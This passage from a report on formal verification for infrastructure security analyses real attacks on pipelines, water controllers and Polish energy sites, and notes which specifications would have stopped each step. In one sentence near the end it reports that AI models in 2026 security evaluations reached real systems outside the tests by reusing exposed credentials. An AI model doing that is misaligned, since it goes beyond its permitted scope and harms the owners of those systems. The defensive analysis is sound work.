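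The utility may not have the source code for old equipment, and the manufacturer may no longer exist. Proofs about machine code avoid part of this problem, but if the proof attempt uncovers a fault, somebody still has to repair the program without its source. Old programming languages cause similar problems. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* mentions a formal description of COBOL from the 1990s that its creators estimated applied to only 40% of the language.

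Changing certified equipment usually means certifying it again. Verification can help if the regulator accepts proofs as evidence. Under aviation rules, Airbus has replaced unit tests of critical flight software with proofs. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites industry surveys that put typical savings at 30–50%, although Airbus has not published its own figures. If its regulator did not accept proofs in place of tests, a utility would have to pay for both the proof and all the old tests.

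Many plants can change critical equipment only when they shut down. American nuclear reactors, for example, refuel every 18 to 24 months. If a fix can be installed only during refuelling and becomes available at a random point in an 18-month cycle, it waits nine months on average. These delays are a good argument for verified software, which should need fewer urgent fixes, but its first installation also has to wait for a shutdown.

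Manufacturers also have little reason to pay for proofs. Fisher and colleagues note that society has not traditionally held software authors responsible for flaws, and that verification might become a very good investment if it did. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act partly does this by requiring manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities, normally for at least five years, but the equipment typically lasts at least twice that long. Every user of shared open-source code benefits from a proof, so each has a reason to let another pay.

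A finished proof doesn't guarantee that people will use the software either. Researchers worked for ten years on miTLS, a verified library for encrypted connections, but few people use it, partly because programs written for OpenSSL would have to be rewritten to use it.

Finally, someone has to maintain the proofs. The agents repaired the xv6 proof quickly, which suggests that this obstacle is shrinking faster than the others. AI helps much less with certification or shutdowns.

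### Rewriting, patching or proving

A utility or a government could spend the same money on rewriting software in a memory-safe language, or on finding and patching bugs with AI. Each removes different faults:

| Fault | Rewriting in Rust | Patching with AI | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message overwrites memory | removed, except in unsafe code | removed where found | excluded for all inputs covered |
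| A message stops the program | often remains | removed where found | excluded if the theorem covers crashes |
| Bob can open a breaker reserved for Alice | remains | removed where found | excluded if the specification forbids it |
| An intruder spreads from one component to another | harder | harder | excluded, except through permitted channels |

If the faulty substation parser were written in Rust, a message with length 252 could no longer overwrite 188 bytes of memory. Depending on the compiler's settings, the program would stop either when the sum overflowed or before the copy went past the end of the buffer. An attacker could no longer take over the controller this way, but could still switch it off. *Kani*, by Tautschnig, Adam and colleagues, lists such stops among the problems that Rust's ordinary checks leave open, along with wrong results and code marked as unsafe.

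Rewriting code in Rust still removes many vulnerabilities. By a common estimate, memory faults cause about 70% of software vulnerabilities, though this figure comes mainly from large C and C++ programs at Microsoft and Google, and the share in industrial controllers may differ. The Great Refactor, a 2025 proposal from the American think tank Institute for Progress, would use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030.

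Translating all existing code into memory-safe languages may not be necessary. On Android, memory faults fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, mainly because Google wrote new code in those languages and left most of the old code alone. This approach works less well for infrastructure, where operators add new code slowly and the old code stays exposed for longer.

For large programs, rewriting probably takes much less work than full verification. A program as long as xv6 would take about 9 person-years to verify by hand, according to the quadratic formula based on seL4. Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed about 0.6 person-years, which is roughly 15 times faster. With the same speed-up, 100,000 tightly connected lines would still take more than 130 person-years. This is a crude estimate from two very different kernels, but the effort of rewriting should grow more nearly in proportion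 to the length of the code. Narrower proofs, such as a proof that a library cannot crash, are closer to rewriting in the effort they take, and they need no new language.

Patching with AI is the quickest of the three options and the only one that needs neither a rewrite nor a specification. It can also find logic bugs that Rust allows. But nobody knows how many faults are left, and every patch has to go through the maintainers and then wait for a shutdown. This may be acceptable for a web server updated every night, but preventing a whole class of faults in advance matters much more for a controller updated once a year.

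The options also work well together, as they did on the helicopter, which had a verified kernel, a mission manager in a memory-safe language and a camera system that nobody had fixed. A water company could similarly put a small verified gateway in front of an old controller for a chlorine pump. The gateway would pass on requests to read measurements and reject any command to exceed a safe dose. The company would not need to change the controller or have its source code.

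This protects the old controller only if every command has to pass through the gateway and the gateway can detect dangerous ones. An overdose is easy to detect because the dose exceeds a limit. A command to stop the pump is harder to classify because operators sometimes have good reason to send one, and the gateway cannot distinguish an operator from an intruder with the operator's password.

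## How infrastructure has been attacked and what proofs would have stopped

People who attack infrastructure often log in with a valid password. A proof holds against attackers of any skill, but only for the property proved, and an attacker who logs in normally may never have to violate that property. Accounts of real attacks, mostly from government agencies, let readers check which steps depended on a software fault.

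### Colonial Pipeline and the Unitronics controllers

In May 2021 criminals encrypted office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. They had entered through a VPN, a service that lets staff reach a company's internal network over the internet. The chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the US Senate that they used an old account that needed only a password and was not supposed to be active.

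Even a VPN with no bugs would have let the attackers in. The missing requirement was a second factor, such as a code from a phone, for every remote login. Engineers could prove that a VPN's software and settings enforce this requirement, although a criminal can sometimes talk an employee into revealing the code.

Investigators found no sign that the criminals had reached the pipeline's controls. The company itself shut the pipeline down for about five days, partly because it could not be sure they hadn't. A proof that nothing on the office network can send commands to the controls might have let the company keep the pipeline running.

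In November 2023 a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers broke into Unitronics controllers at water facilities in several US states. One victim was the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa (WaterISAC, 2023). The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners link the group to Iran's Revolutionary Guard (CISA, 2023). The controllers were reachable from the internet. The attackers likely got in with the factory password, according to the agencies' advisory, quoted in Industrial Cyber's *US, Israeli security agencies warn of Iranian IRGC executing malicious cyber activity*.

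This took very little skill, and a proof of memory safety would not have prevented it. A different specification would have:

*The controller accepts no command from the network until its owner has replaced the factory password.*

A manufacturer could prove this, but adopting the rule matters more, because a product that followed it would have stopped these attacks even if it had only been tested.

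### Volt Typhoon

In February 2024 CISA, the FBI, the NSA and partner agencies published an advisory about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group. The group had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis.

The group typically entered networks by exploiting faults in the routers, firewalls and VPN devices at their edge. In one confirmed case, it probably used a buffer overflow in a FortiGate firewall that the victim had not patched. The substation parser had the same kind of fault. A memory-safety proof covering the affected firewall code would have ruled out the overflow.

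Once inside, the group mostly used administrators' passwords and Windows' built-in tools, so its activity looked like ordinary maintenance. The proof would therefore have stopped the initial break-in but none of the later steps. A group prepared to wait for years would presumably have looked for another way in.

### The Polish wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, attackers tried to destroy equipment at energy sites across Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, covers attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large heat and power plant. CERT Polska links the attacks to a group that The Hacker News (2026) connects with Russia's security service, the FSB. The security companies ESET and Dragos suspect a different group.

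Every farm had a FortiGate device, serving as both firewall and VPN, that was reachable from the internet and accepted logins without a second factor. The attackers wiped these devices afterwards, so investigators could not establish how the attackers got in. Some of the devices had previously had flaws that let outsiders run their own code. Companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have given access to many farms.

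The attackers then logged in to the controllers that connect each farm to the grid operator. Most were Hitachi devices with a default account that could replace the firmware, their built-in software. The attackers installed corrupted firmware, which made the controllers restart endlessly. The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity.

Newer Hitachi firmware could check the manufacturer's digital signature on an update, but the owner had to switch the check on, and none had. Until version 13.7.7, a fault would have let the attackers bypass the check anyway. A useful specification has to deal with both problems:

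*In every configuration, the controller installs only firmware with a valid signature from the manufacturer.*

If the specification instead began "when signature checking is on", the manufacturer could fix the bypass, prove the theorem and still sell controllers that accept corrupted firmware by default.

At the large plant, which heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, the attackers used VPN accounts that had no second factor. They collected administrators' credentials and then distributed a file-destroying program through Windows' normal mechanism for managing a company's computers. CERT Polska mentions no exploited software fault in describing these steps. Detection software stopped the program on more than 100 machines when the program began to alter decoy files, even though the attackers had valid credentials.

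The manufacturer's case shows that a fault can do damage long after it has been patched. The manufacturer's FortiGate device had once been vulnerable, and somebody had stolen its configuration and posted it on a criminal forum. The thief probably used the old fault. If so, a proof made before the theft would have helped, but a later one could not have made the stolen data secret again.

### From a wind farm to a heating plant

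A smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people, lost its steam turbine and water treatment system the same morning. Its staff at first blamed a contractor. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reconstructs how the attackers reached it:

1. They broke into a wind farm's network through its VPN device.
2. They logged in to the farm's mobile router, which connected to a private mobile network that the grid operator managed.
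3. They searched that network and found a controller belonging to the heating plant, which still had its default administrator password.
4. They used this controller to enter the plant's internal network, and explored it for a week.
5. They switched several Siemens controllers to stop mode and locked them with a password.

The staff reset the controllers and reloaded backups, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

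The router is an example of an incomplete specification. The grid operator required its communication with the farm's controller to run over a serial link, which makes it harder for an intruder at the farm to attack the operator. The farm met this requirement, but no requirement covered the router's administration page, which the attackers could reach over a second cable. The installers had replaced the router's default password, and CERT Polska could not determine whether the attackers had obtained the new one or exploited a fault.

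The private network also let any device connect to any other. The missing rule was:

*A device at one site cannot open a connection to a device at another.*

This is a property of the network's settings, so engineers can check it without verifying any device's software, and could do so with tools similar to the verified analyzer for iptables firewall rules. The rule would have blocked this route even if the attackers fully controlled the router, so it seems a much better place to start than a proof about the router's code. CERT Polska's surveys found that the permissive setting was common in Poland.

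The last step used a legitimate function that engineers sometimes need for stopping a controller. The attackers set passwords on the controllers, which suggests that the controllers had no passwords before.

### What each step relied on

| Attack | Step | Relied on | Specification that would have excluded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline | enter through the VPN | stolen password | no remote login without a second factor |
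| Colonial Pipeline | encrypt office files | legitimate function | none that is easy to state |
| Unitronics | log in to the controllers | default password | no commands until the owner changes the password |
| Volt Typhoon | enter through an edge device | software fault | memory safety, in the confirmed case |
| Volt Typhoon | spread through the network | stolen passwords | a second factor for administrators |
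| Volt Typhoon | stay unnoticed | legitimate function | none that is easy to state |
| Polish farms | enter through the VPN | unknown: password or software fault | a second factor, and no outside message can run code |
| Polish farms | log in to the controllers | default password | as for Unitronics |
| Polish farms | install corrupted firmware | misconfiguration | only signed firmware, in every configuration |
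| Large Polish plant | enter through the VPN | password without a second factor | no remote login without a second factor |
| Large Polish plant | distribute a destructive program | legitimate function | none that is easy to state |
| Smaller Polish plant | log in to the farm's router | unknown: password or software fault | administration page unreachable from the farm's network |
| Smaller Polish plant | cross the private network | misconfiguration | no connections between sites |
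| Smaller Polish plant | log in to the plant's controller | default password | as for Unitronics |
| Smaller Polish plant | stop the turbine's controllers | legitimate function, apparently without authentication | stop only on an authenticated command |

Of these 15 steps, one clearly used a software fault and two more may have. Crash-freedom or memory-safety proofs like those for the 123 libraries would have ruled out three steps at most. Richer specifications would have ruled out 12, but most of those specifications are rules about passwords and network settings, which a company can follow without proving anything. The attacks are few and not a random sample, and investigators often cannot recover the evidence that would reveal a software fault.

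### What breach statistics add

Software faults play a larger role in general statistics on breaches. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual study of data breaches, covers more than 22,000 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. Exploited vulnerabilities were the first known step in 31% of them, up from 20% a year earlier. Stolen or guessed credentials came first in 13%, or 16% by the previous year's method of counting. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a similar figure for exploited vulnerabilities, 32%, based on the security company Mandiant's own investigations.

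Classifying breaches only by how attackers first got in understates the role of credentials. Verizon found that attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches. Volt Typhoon's intrusions would be classified as exploitation, although most of what the group did after getting in depended on credentials.

The statistics are also probably a better guide to spying and extortion than to sabotage. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if somebody obtained data, so destroying a controller's firmware does not qualify by itself. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) lists espionage as a motive in 71% of the 597 breaches at utilities.

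A memory-safety proof would not rule out every exploited vulnerability. In data from the security company Rapid7 (2026), the most common root cause was unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from received data and an attacker can send data that makes it run harmful code. Rapid7 also lists memory corruption and flaws that let attackers skip the login. To rule out the deserialization and login flaws, the specifications would have to state that no message determines which code runs and that no protected request succeeds without a valid login. CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit even includes the default password on the Unitronics controllers.

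Network edge devices are probably where proofs about code would help most. They receive messages from anyone on the internet, and a few manufacturers supply very many customers. Attacks on network equipment rose from 1.5% to 5% of breaches in Verizon's data, though Eclypsium (2026) notes that part of the increase comes from a change in how Verizon classifies cases. SecurityWeek reports that edge devices and VPNs were the target in 22% of vulnerability exploitation in Verizon's previous report, up from 3%. Kutscher says spies favour these devices because the usual detection software does not run on them. The verified firewall that Dalrymple proposed for ARIA's programme would apply proofs to this kind of device.

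Patching does not keep up with attacks. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities they had from CISA's catalogue, and the median time to do so was 43 days. Mandiant estimates that exploitation now begins, on average, seven days before a patch exists, so even an operator who installs every patch immediately can still be exposed. A proof excludes the fault before the product ships, and this seems the best argument for proofs in the breach data.

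### How AI changes attacks

AI models have become much better at hacking in tests. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, which contained no planted flaw. On 1 December 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, called this "a significant step up in cyber capability".

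The evidence from real attacks is less dramatic. In Verizon's data, fewer than 2.5% of observations of AI-assisted malware involved techniques with at most one known earlier example. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote part of the program that destroyed files at the Polish manufacturer. That part used a shortcut, apparently to save time, but the shortcut was slower than overwriting the whole file.

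On 3 November 2026, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents because AI can find old vulnerabilities at a new scale. Experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used no new kinds of weakness, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). *Cyber chief* (NCSC, 2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

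### Whether attackers would switch to passwords

Cheap exploits could make proofs more valuable, because a fault that nobody would have bothered to exploit becomes dangerous. But once the faults are gone, attackers could turn to passwords and people instead, which would make proofs less valuable. A simple calculation shows when each effect dominates. Let *f* be the chance that a site has a software fault the attacker can exploit, and *p* the chance that it has a password or setting the attacker can abuse. If the two are independent,

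chance of a break-in = 1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*).

A proof that removed every exploitable fault would set *f* to zero and leave *p*. The numbers here are invented:

| | *f* | *p* | Break-in now | Break-in without software faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| AI helps only with exploits | 80% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| AI helps with both | 80% | 90% | 98% | 90% |
| AI helps with both, but the site secures its logins | 80% | 10% | 82% | 10% |

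If AI helps attackers only with exploits, the proof's benefit grows from 10 percentage points to 40. If AI also helps them find weak passwords and settings, the benefit falls to 8 points, but securing logins as well raises it to 72. So each kind of defence makes the other more valuable.

There is good evidence that AI helps with passwords too. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

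Attackers also change methods when one stops working. Mandiant found that email phishing fell to 6% of intrusions in 2025 as technical controls improved, while telephone phishing rose to 11%. In attacks on cloud services, exploits accounted for only 6% and telephone phishing for 23%, according to SecurityWeek. Cloud providers usually patch their own software, so these attacks may give some idea of what happens when attackers have few software faults left to exploit. The comparison is rough, because two criminal groups were behind much of the telephone phishing.

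State attackers seem especially likely to keep trying. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting British infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believes about 75% were linked to states. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers failed to log in to the firewall, scanned the network instead, and tried the firewall again three days later.

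Attackers who switch methods do not always succeed. At some of the Polish farms, the computers that display the substation's status did not use the default administrator password. The attackers tried to guess the password, failed, and left those computers undamaged.
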